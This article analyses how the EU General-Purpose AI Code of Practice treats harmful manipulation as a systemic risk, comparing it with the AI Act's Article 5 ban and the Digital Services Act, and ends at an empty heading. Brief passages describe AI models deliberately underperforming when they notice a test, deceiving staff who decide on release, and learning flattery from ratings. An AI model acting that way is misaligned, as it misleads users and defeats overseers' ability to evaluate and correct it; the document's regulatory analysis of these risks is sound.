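# Harmful manipulation as a systemic risk under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

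## What is the EU Code of Practice, and which AI models does its safety chapter cover?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for developers of general-purpose models of every size. The third, on safety and security, covers only the most advanced models. A company that signs this chapter agrees to assess four named risks for each such model: weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is roughly the use of AI to distort what large numbers of people, or a few powerful ones, believe and do.

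The Code rests on the Act, so the Act's categories decide which models the safety chapter covers.

### The AI Act's two levels of duty

The Act distinguishes an AI model from the products that people build on it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a page from that non-profit's online copy of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one with "significant generality" that can do many kinds of task competently and that other companies can build into many applications. Familiar examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market.

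*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, lists the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) publicly available, are exempt from the first two duties. The exemption does not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's upper category.

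Providers in the upper category have further duties under Article 55, on top of the ones above:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the Union, whether the risks come from developing the model, selling it or using it.
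- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 requires providers to assess "systemic risks" but does not name specific ones, such as manipulation or bioweapons.

### Which models have systemic risk

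Two definitions in Article 3 of the Act largely determine which models the chapter covers. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) reprints both in an appendix. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the ..." general-purpose models, so the standard rises whenever somebody releases a better model. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers that predates the Code, says that the models in this category will change over time and that their developers were, at the time, "a handful of companies".

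Article 3(65) defines "systemic risk", and the definition has three parts, all of which Samwald and colleagues treat as essential:

- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of harm, actual or reasonably foreseeable, to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
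- Its effects can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning through all the companies and products that depend on the model.

The first part narrows the definition considerably. If a much weaker model could do the same harm just as well, the risk is hard to call specific to high-impact capabilities.

Comparing every new model with the most advanced models would be slow and open to argument, so the Act also sets a numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.

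The threshold creates only a presumption, so a provider whose model exceeds it can contest the classification. To succeed, the provider must demonstrate from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

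The Commission also has to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, it was still 10²⁵. A fixed threshold doesn't quite fit a relative definition, because as training runs grow, more models exceed it, including some that are no longer near the frontier.

A model usually enters the category because of the amount of compute used to train it, regardless of how persuasive it is. Its provider must then assess manipulation along with the other systemic risks.

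Developers publish the same model in several versions, with different tools, further training or safeguards. For most purposes in the safety chapter, Samwald and colleagues define "model" to cover the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. A provider therefore cannot assess only the chatbot that customers see. The chapter applies to models, not finished AI systems, but the assessment should still take account of software that others can foreseeably add around the model and the computing power available when it runs.

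### How the Code relates to the Act

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. The chairs and vice-chairs say in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they got the job nine months before the Code appeared. Three working groups shared the work on the safety chapter. Matthias Samwald chaired the one on identifying and assessing risks, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, the one on companies' internal governance. Six vice-chairs worked with them. Other experts wrote the chapters on transparency and copyright.

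Nobody has to sign. Article 55 gives a provider a choice of ways to show that it meets its duties:

- It can rely on a code of practice, but only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request.
- Once such a standard exists, it can follow that, and the law will then presume that it complies with whatever the standard covers.
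- It can do neither and demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission will assess.

A company that refuses to sign still has all its duties under Article 55 and must find its own way to prove that it meets them.

Signing the Code is weaker evidence of compliance with the AI Act than meeting a harmonised standard would be. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. But the Code states in its objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory could in principle keep every commitment and still breach the Act. It could also break a commitment without breaching the Act, if it met the legal duty in another way. If the Code and the Act define a term differently, the Act's definition applies.

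The benefits of signing are mostly practical. The European Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, so companies know in advance what the regulator will examine. Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

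### Dates

The Code and the Act's rules for general-purpose models have come into effect in stages. The last three dates below are in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

- 10 July 2025: the Commission published the Code.
- 2 August 2025: the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, and every model released from that day had to comply.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties.
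- 2 August 2027: providers must have brought models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

These dates did not change when the EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems, banned systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, and simplified paperwork for smaller companies. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111* still includes the 2027 deadline for older models. The definitions of high-impact capabilities and systemic risk in Article 3 are also unchanged. In the official version on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, the only changes to that article concern the term "safety component" and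 two categories of smaller company.

Enforcement also began on schedule. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 21 companies in September 2026 that had signed the Code as a whole. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are the best known as model developers. The other large North American signatories are IBM, ServiceNow, WRITER and Cohere. Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs are German, LINAGORA and Pleias are French, and Almawave, Domyn and Fastweb are Italian. The remaining signatories are Dweve, Bria AI, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta.

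xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the safety chapter. It has to show by other means that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. For harmful manipulation this makes no difference, because xAI has accepted the same commitments on systemic risk as the others.

Meta, which develops the Llama models, refused to sign the Code, as Bertuzzi reported on 1 August 2025. A year later, the Commission's list of signatories still did not include Meta or the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Article 55 applies to any of these companies that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, whether or not it has signed.

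The list was longer at the start, when Kroet (2025), writing for the broadcaster Euronews, reported some 26 first signatories. Its length is a poor guide to the safety chapter's reach, because a company that makes only smaller models can sign the whole Code and have nothing to do under that chapter, and the Commission's list does not separate such companies from the rest. The Commission gives a better indication in an answer headed *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, where it states that "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are putting it into practice.

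### What a signatory takes on

Most of the commitments in the safety chapter concern two documents. The first is the Safety and Security Framework, which covers the whole company. A signatory uses it to describe how it assesses systemic risks, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, what safeguards it would need as risks grow, and who inside the company is responsible. The chapter (Samwald et al.) requires the company to confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model in the upper category, and at least two weeks before placing that model on the market. The company must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. After that, it must check at least once a year whether the Framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it.

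The second document, the Model Report, covers a single model and records the risks the company identified, the tests it ran and the safeguards it chose. The company must submit it to the AI Office before releasing the model. Outsiders see much less, because signatories publish only summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and only where this is needed to reduce systemic risk, as the Future of Life Institute notes. Some models that are no more dangerous than existing ones are exempt from publishing even these summaries.

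A signatory must assess both the systemic risks it identifies itself and the four "specified systemic risks" in Appendix 1.4 of the chapter. Its own search starts from the five broad areas of harm in the Act's definition and from examples such as major accidents, damage to public mental health and the concentration of power. It must assess the four specified risks whatever that search finds, though it may conclude from the assessment that its model poses little of a specified risk.

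The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk is that a model enables attacks or accidents involving such materials, for instance by making the weapons easier for malicious people to obtain. Loss of control is the risk that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Cyber offence is the risk that a model enables sophisticated, large-scale cyber-attacks, including on critical infrastructure. Harmful manipulation is the risk that a model enables someone to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

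## What does the Code count as harmful manipulation?

The Code's entry on harmful manipulation, in Appendix 1.4, has three sentences, and only the first sets conditions. That sentence covers risks from "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The distortion must occur "by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" and use "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting".

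Under the Code, the risk always includes a significant improvement in the capabilities for those three means, especially in long conversations ("multi-turn interactions") and where people don't notice the influence or can't reasonably detect it. These capabilities could damage democratic processes and fundamental rights, including through the exploitation of people because of legally protected characteristics, such as age or religion.

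A few small words determine how binding each phrase is. In the Code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues define "including", and by extension "includes", as introducing an open list that is also the minimum the term covers. A signatory's assessment must therefore cover significant gains in persuasive ability. "Particularly" only emphasises long conversations and undetected influence, so a single message that openly names its sender can still qualify. According to the entry, such capabilities "could" undermine democracy, so nobody has to show damage to an election for the risk to count.

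### Enabling strategic distortion

The word "enabling" covers a model that could help a person or organisation manipulate people, even if the model doesn't manipulate anyone itself. The word fits less well when a model manipulates people with no human plan behind it, because it isn't enabling anyone. Excluding such behaviour would still be hard to defend, because Appendix 1.3, on the sources of risk, lists a model's own tendency to manipulate or deceive.

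The Code does not define "strategic". In ordinary use the word implies a plan and a goal, which excludes mistakes. A chatbot that gives a million people the wrong election date because of an error distorts their beliefs, but not strategically. The developer may still have to deal with the error under another heading, since the Code lists false content and risks to democratic processes among the examples that signatories must draw on when they search for further systemic risks. That protection is weaker, though, because signatories can conclude that such errors pose no systemic risk.

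Flattery is a harder case because it is unclear whether it counts as "strategic". Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, so a model can learn to tell people what they want to hear even though nobody planned it.

The most difficult word is "distortion", because the Code has no test for telling it apart from ordinary changes of mind, such as those prompted by better evidence. The AI Act has such a test in Article 5(1)(a), its ban on manipulative AI. A technique distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, appreciable impairment means a substantial loss of that ability, beyond minor influence.

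Signatories could reasonably borrow the test, but it concerns decisions, and the Code also covers beliefs. The Code can cover a campaign that convinces half a country that its last election was fraudulent, even if nobody acts on that belief. It can also cover a campaign that keeps voters at home without changing what they think of any candidate.

### Large populations and high-stakes decision-makers

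The requirement about targets excludes most everyday manipulation, in which one person works on another and little depends on the outcome for anyone else.

The Code doesn't specify how many people make a population "large" or which posts make someone a high-stakes decision-maker. A prime minister or the governor of a central bank plainly qualifies, while the mayor of a small town probably doesn't. For doubtful cases, the Code's recitals include a rule of interpretation: signatories should read Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. On that approach, the consequences of a decision matter more than the rank of the person making it. A junior analyst could count if her briefings reliably determine what the governor does.

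Harmful manipulation may also include a model misleading the AI company staff who decide whether to release it, since releasing a dangerous model is a high-stakes decision. This case fits more obviously under loss of control, whose entry in the Code explicitly mentions deception, but nothing in the Code prevents the two risks from overlapping.

### Persuasion as a means of manipulation

Philosophers commonly distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which means offering someone reasons and leaving them to judge those reasons. A manipulator gets round that judgement or corrupts it. Some philosophers think manipulation bypasses reasoning, others that it tricks people into a mistake such as a false belief or a misplaced fear, and others that it relies on pressure just short of coercion.

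The European Commission makes a similar distinction in its guidelines, because the ban in Article 5 does not apply to lawful persuasion. It says manipulation is mostly covert and often exploits cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses, whereas persuasion is open, relies on accurate information and leaves people free to choose, though it may appeal to their emotions as well as their reason. Consent can also make a difference. In the Commission's example, a language course that uses subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if the learners know about them and freely agree. The guidelines are less convincing where they describe persuasion as aligning the interests of both sides, since a campaign leaflet can mainly serve the party that printed it without being manipulative.

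The Code, by contrast, lists persuasion alongside deception as a means of harmful manipulation. Read alone, the list would cover honest argument. But the word "distortion" suggests that honest argument is excluded, because a person who changes her mind for good reasons has not had her beliefs distorted.

The two are consistent if one separates the harm from the capability. The harm requires distortion, but the sentence on capabilities has no such requirement, so a significant gain in persuasive power counts whether or not anyone has yet abused it. This reading makes practical sense because the skill that lets a model talk someone out of a conspiracy theory may work equally well for talking someone into one. A developer that finds its new model far more persuasive than the last therefore can't dismiss the result just because all the arguments in the test were honest.

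Honest arguments might also distort beliefs if there are enough of them. Suppose a campaign sends each voter only the true facts most likely to persuade them and omits any that count against its candidate. Each message might pass as rational persuasion, but together they would give the voter a one-sided picture. EU consumer law already addresses this problem on a smaller scale, where the European Commission cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. It is an open question whether a campaign's selective use of true facts counts as distortion under the Code.

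### Deception and personalised targeting

Deception is the only one of the three means with an entry in the glossary, where Samwald and colleagues define it as model behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others". True statements can count if they mislead, even if the model doesn't intend them to. A single slip doesn't count, because the behaviour must be systematic. The definition also covers behaviour by which a model evades oversight, such as noticing that it is in a test and deliberately doing badly. That part mainly concerns loss of control, but the Code uses one definition for both risks.

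The definition leaves a gap for manipulation because it covers only what the model does. If a propagandist asks a model for a fake news report and then publishes it as real, the propagandist has deceived people but the model arguably has not. This gap matters little in practice, because "persuasion" and "personalised targeting" have no such restriction and the recitals call for the whole chapter to be read in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

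Personalised targeting usually means using information about people to choose whom to address or what to tell them. Because the entry lists it as a separate means, a tailored message can count as harmful manipulation even if everything in it is true, provided that it distorts people's beliefs or behaviour.

### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

How persuasive a model can be is only part of the risk. In Appendix 1.3, Samwald and colleagues list possible sources of systemic risk under three headings, and several items under each bear on manipulation:

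- Capabilities are what a model can do. Besides "capabilities to manipulate, persuade, or deceive", the relevant ones include long-range planning, which a sustained campaign needs, and handling images, audio and video, which a convincing fake may need.
- Propensities are what a model tends to do. Examples are a tendency to use its capabilities harmfully, to produce misinformation or to obscure where its information comes from.
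- Affordances and context are the circumstances in which people use the model. They include its access to tools, the number of its users, how easily someone can strip out its safeguards, how many malicious actors there are and how motivated they are, and how vulnerable the surrounding society is.

These don't always occur together. A model that never manipulates anyone unprompted may still be very useful to a propagandist who asks it to. A less capable model with a mild tendency to mislead people could do more damage if hundreds of millions talk to it every day. The appendix lists all of these as potential sources of risk, and the list is not exhaustive, so a signatory can't rule out the risk because a model scores low on any one of them.

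### The ban on manipulative techniques in Article 5

The Code commits developers to assessing the risk of harmful manipulation, whereas Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans a practice. Breaching the ban carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and the Commission's guidelines on it are not binding.

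The ban binds companies that provide AI systems and also those who use them, whatever the size of the model. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt, but the European Commission does not extend this to criminals. Its guidelines divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
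- These techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group.
- The distorted behaviour causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Its severity, scale and duration, and the vulnerability of the victims, help determine whether it is significant. One victim is enough, which differs greatly from the Code.

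The ban is hard to apply to elections. The guidelines treat harm to society mainly as something that can accompany harm to individuals, and a voter tricked into backing a candidate has suffered no injury and lost no money. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025), a civil-society critique of the Code, describes the requirements of significant harm and a direct causal link as very strict. The Commission is more lenient on causation than this suggests, since it requires only a plausible link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm, but significant harm is still difficult to identify.

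Manipulation can count even if nobody intends it, despite the word "purposefully". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* makes the same point. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they get better ratings during training. The Commission exempts merely incidental manipulative behaviour, as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm.

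A developer that offers its own chatbot must assess the model under the Code, and it must not release a chatbot that is reasonably likely to break the ban.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, has its own list of systemic risks. Only providers of very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, must assess these risks. They must examine the design, functioning and use of their services for such risks and then reduce them.

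The threshold of harm is low. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the wording of Article 34, which covers "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". The article also covers harm to public health and to minors, and "serious negative consequences" for people's physical and mental well-being. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) advise platforms on reducing risks to elections.

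Neither intent nor manipulation is required here. A recommendation system that keeps showing people angry posts could harm civic discourse even if nobody is trying to persuade anyone. But platforms must consider deliberate manipulation of their service as a factor that makes the risks worse.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) used to concern social networks and search engines far more than AI developers. That changed on 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function are only part of its audience, and that how far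 the DSA applies to ordinary chat is unsettled. They see a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If that is right, OpenAI will have to examine ChatGPT's effects on elections under the DSA and the underlying model's persuasive powers under the AI Act.

The European Partnership for Democracy wants the Code to follow the Digital Services Act by adding a separate category for civic discourse and electoral processes. The category would name concrete threats, such as synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting and forged election records. The Partnership is not quite right that the Code mentions risks to democracy only in the entry on manipulation, since Appendix 1.1 also lists democratic processes among its examples. Its complaint that the entry is vague is stronger, because the entry doesn't name any threats to elections. But a category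 as broad as the one in the Digital Services Act would fit poorly in the Code, which covers only risks specific to the most capable models, because many negative effects on public debate can occur without advanced AI.

### Five cases

The Code requires a signatory to ask whether its model could enable conduct like the five examples below, and whether that possibility belongs under harmful manipulation. It isn't a rule for judging individual incidents. The other two columns show how the ban and the Digital Services Act would treat the same conduct.

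| Case | Harmful manipulation under the Code | Article 5 ban | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam on one pensioner | No | Yes, if the loss is significant | One scam is not a systemic risk |
| Covert campaign aimed at two million voters | Yes | Doubtful, because of the harm required | Yes, for very large platforms that carry it |
| Tailored deception of one central banker | Yes | Possibly | Rarely relevant |
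| Openly labelled campaign chatbot | Only if it distorts beliefs or behaviour | Only with manipulative techniques and significant harm | Only on a very large service |
| Companion app that fosters dependence | Doubtful | Yes, if serious harm is likely | Only if the app is a very large service |

The scam against one pensioner falls outside the Code's definition, however cruel it is, because it doesn't target a large population and her decision about her savings is not high-stakes in the Code's sense. If a gang uses a model to hold personal conversations with half a million pensioners, that should count, because the gang is targeting a large population one member at a time and choosing its victims by age. The case of thousands of unrelated swindlers who each use the model on a few victims is less clear. None of them targets a large population, but the model enables all of them, and the Act's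 definition of systemic risk concerns effects that spread at scale, which favours including them.

Article 5 of the AI Act directly protects an individual pensioner. The European Commission lists a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to carry out a scam among its examples of deceptive techniques. If the swindler exploits the reduced mental capacity of old age, Article 5(1)(b) applies instead. It bans the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation.

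The covert campaign is the clearest case. Two million people are more than the whole electorate of Slovenia or Estonia, the organisers have a plan, and the voters don't know who is trying to influence them. The campaign counts whether or not it would change the result. The signatory may still conclude that its model adds little, perhaps because the organisers could do as well with hired writers and an older model.

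The central banker is enough as a single target, because the entry covers large populations "or" high-stakes decision-makers. Reading the plural "decision-makers" as requiring more than one target would exclude the deception of one person who can move interest rates for a whole currency area. A single forged memo might not be "systematic" enough for the glossary's definition of deception, but if the forger has fitted it to the banker's known views, it still counts as personalised targeting. Article 5 could also apply, since the person harmed need not be the person the system deceived, though it might be difficult to trace a particular loss back to the memo.

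The Code's wording is least helpful for the labelled chatbot. A political party is using persuasion on a large population for a strategic purpose, and the label alone is no defence, because the entry emphasises concealment but doesn't require it. The case therefore depends on whether the chatbot distorts anything. It doesn't if it explains the party's programme and answers questions accurately, but it probably does if it invents figures, or detects that a voter is anxious and exploits that. Voters can see from the label that they are talking to a machine, but they may not realise that it has picked its arguments to suit them.

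The same distinction matters under Article 5, which the European Commission interprets as covering techniques that people are aware of but can't resist. The AI Act separately classes AI systems intended to influence votes as high-risk. The developer of the underlying model usually can't know which kind of chatbot its customers will build, so it has to consider both.

A companion app is a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner. It resembles the Code's description in that it may have millions of users, holds long conversations and adapts to each person. But the company behind it may only want people to keep using it. Whether that is a "strategic distortion" of their behaviour depends on how much dependence one regards as distortion. If the app also steered its users' politics, there would be little doubt that it was distorting their behaviour.

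Whether the Article 5 ban applies depends on the likely harm. To illustrate the kind of psychological harm the ban addresses, the European Commission describes an app that makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour. It also gives the example of a human-like, engaging app that falls outside the ban because it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b), because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it may still break the ban on manipulative techniques.

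A developer that doesn't regard dependence as manipulation must still consider it as possible damage to public mental health in its own search for systemic risks. But it would then have more freedom to decide that the risk isn't systemic and needs no further analysis.

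## Why is manipulation on the same list as weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control?

Manipulation has been on the Code's mandatory list since the first draft, which the European Commission published on 14 November 2024. The drafters rewrote its entry in each new version but never removed it. Large-scale illegal discrimination, by contrast, was mandatory in the first two drafts and optional from the third.

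### Four versions of the entry

The first version was the broadest. It called the risk "Persuasion and manipulation" and covered large-scale persuasion as such, along with "large-scale disinformation or misinformation". Its examples included election interference, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". That last harm could occur without a manipulator, just because millions of people put their questions to the same few chatbots. The other five risks on the list were cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research and discrimination.

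Five weeks later, the chairs renamed the entry "Large-scale, harmful manipulation" in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They now listed persuasion as one of the capabilities behind the risk rather than a risk in itself. They also removed misinformation and gave election interference and "coordinated and sophisticated manipulation campaigns" as the examples. The draft included their considerations for choosing the risks. Some came from the Act's definition and some from the nature of the harm, such as its speed. The rest were practical: whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether a developer could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how.

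The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, of March 2025, was the narrowest draft on what counted as harm. Its entry on "Harmful manipulation" covered only changes in behaviour, where people took decisions they would not otherwise have taken and this caused, or was likely to cause, "significant harm on a large scale". The chairs took most of this from the ban in Article 5 and referred signatories to the Commission's guidelines on the ban. The entry no longer mentioned elections, and risks to democratic processes and from false content were now on a separate list "for potential consideration".

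The third draft was stricter in other ways. It added large-scale fraud and the manipulation of "high-stakes decision makers". Signatories would also have had to assume the risk existed unless they could rule out, beyond reasonable doubt, that a system built on their model could use the banned techniques. It's hard to see how the developer of any fluent chatbot could have ruled that out.

The final text restored the references to beliefs and democratic processes in the entry on harmful manipulation. It replaced fraud, the link to Article 5 and the requirement of significant harm with the condition that the manipulation targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* turned most of the optional list into examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they look for risks themselves.

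### What the chairs and their critics said

The chairs explained in the third draft that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the omitted risks serious, but thought that other parts of the AI Act, or laws such as the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, dealt with them better. Either reason could have justified removing manipulation too, since propaganda existed long before advanced AI and the Digital Services Act already covers harm to elections. In their summaries of changes to the list, the chairs don't explain why they kept manipulation.

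Most of the public criticism came from people who wanted a longer list. On 25 March 2025, politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. According to Fortune (2025), they objected that testing models for discrimination and the spread of disinformation had become "entirely voluntary". They argued that the chairs had confused how a model is classified with which risks its developer must assess. A model's capabilities help decide whether it belongs in the Act's upper category, but in their view the developer of any model in that category must assess every systemic risk, including risks to democracy. This reading is hard to reconcile with Article 3(65), which includes a link to high-impact capabilities in its definition of systemic risk.

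5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter that the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and others also signed, took the negotiators' side. It mainly concerned fundamental rights and child sexual abuse material, but it also addressed the argument that the list should be short because many harms arise in finished products, whose makers should handle them. The signatories replied that the Act requires model developers to assess systemic risks even when someone else must assess the same risks.

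Other groups concentrated on scale or on information:

- In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the group's European office argued that advanced models amplify existing risks through their "unprecedented scale" as well as their new capabilities.
- CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, complained that the assessment of threats to democratic processes had become optional.
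- Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process on 2 April 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*. It cited deepfakes, mass disinformation and the influence of the technology industry. Its director, Thibaut Bruttin, told Eunews that the draft had no concrete provision to protect access to reliable information.

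The European Partnership for Democracy found the final entry vague but welcomed it as a starting point. It also criticised the drafting process, in which civil society made up 11% of participants and industry nearly half.

Industry had less to say about manipulation. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported that twelve European digital associations called the third draft an encouraging but insufficient step. Their complaint was about reporting duties. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, objected to the list itself. Its comment on the first draft, *EU AI Act*, criticised an over-representation of "remote and speculative risks" that followed the definitions of some large developers and shut out smaller ones. That complaint fits loss of control much better than manipulation, since election interference is hardly speculative.

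The chairs returned to the subject in their statement on the final text, asking the European Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". This is the Code's hardest criterion for manipulation to meet.

### The three essential characteristics

The drafters considered the three parts of the Act's definition of systemic risk when they chose the four specified risks. Appendix 1.2 of the Code calls these parts essential characteristics. A developer can't leave manipulation out of its assessment by arguing that the drafters were wrong to include it.

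First, the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. If "specific" means that only models with those capabilities can create the risk, manipulation does not qualify, because a propagandist can hire writers or use an old free model. Cyber offence would not qualify either, since hackers can also work without the newest AI. "Specific" could mean, more loosely, that better models make the risk worse. But the Code lists "increases with model capabilities" as a separate, contributing characteristic, which would be redundant if this essential characteristic meant the same thing.

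A better test is whether part of the risk depends on abilities that weaker models lack. For manipulation, these might be holding thousands of long, tailored conversations at once, or running a campaign for weeks and adjusting it to the results. Mass-producing fake news articles would not qualify. On this reading, the drafters had good reason to drop misinformation and emphasise long conversations. Manipulation passes the test if frontier models are better at such work, which only experiments can settle. If persuasive ability later stops improving and ordinary models catch up, the risk will no longer be specific to frontier models, even if it is still serious.

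The second characteristic, a significant impact on the EU market, is easier to satisfy. Harm to society as a whole counts, so a manipulated national election would clearly qualify, though people can disagree about how likely that is.

Finally, the impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain. If a model tends to manipulate its users, every product built on it may inherit the tendency. A deliberate manipulation campaign fits this criterion less well, because it spreads mainly through social networks and messaging apps. The same is true of biological weapons, since a pandemic spreads from person to person rather than between software products. Manipulation therefore meets this criterion at least as well as biological weapons do.

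### Manipulation and biological weapons compared

The Code also lists six contributing characteristics. It doesn't weight them or require a minimum number, so they can strengthen a case for treating a risk as systemic but can't decide it. Biological weapons are a useful comparison because few people dispute their place on the list of systemic risks.

| Characteristic | Harmful manipulation | Biological weapons |
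|---|---|---|
| Grows with capability | Partly, since crude propaganda needs little skill | Yes, since the difficult steps need expert help |
| Grows with reach | Strongly | Weakly, since one malicious user may be enough |
| High velocity | Usually slow, but fast in a crisis or just before a vote | Fast once a contagious pathogen is loose |
| Compounding or cascading | Yes | Yes |
| Hard to reverse | Sometimes | Almost always |
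| Asymmetric impact | Considerable | Extreme |

Manipulation has a stronger claim than weapons to be on the list when judged by reach. A model that slightly slants its answers on politics matters little with a thousand users but a great deal with several hundred million. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even if only a few people have access, as long as one of them wants to use the pathogen.

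Manipulation, like a pandemic, can create other risks. A pandemic overwhelms hospitals and interrupts trade. Manipulation can weaken a society's response to another emergency, for instance by persuading people to ignore health advice during an outbreak. It could also contribute to loss of control if a model misled the people responsible for overseeing it.

The harm from manipulation is often easier to reverse than the harm from a biological attack. People can correct a false belief, although many won't, and voters can remove a government at the next election. Some consequences last longer, such as a referendum result or a war that began with a deception. But nobody can reverse the deaths from a biological attack, and a pathogen that has spread around the world may never disappear.

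The asymmetry is smaller for manipulation than for a contagious pathogen. AI lets a small team do work that used to need an office full of writers, but the team still has to find an audience and compete for its attention, whereas a pathogen can spread whether or not anyone notices it.

The manipulation entry combines two risks, one of which is much more like biological weapons than the other. Manipulating a large population is usually slow and depends on reaching many people, whereas deceiving one general or central banker can take an afternoon, needs no mass audience and may lead to an irreversible decision. The chairs brought in this second kind, which most resembles the other risks on the list, when they added high-stakes decision-makers in the third draft.

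### The case for inclusion

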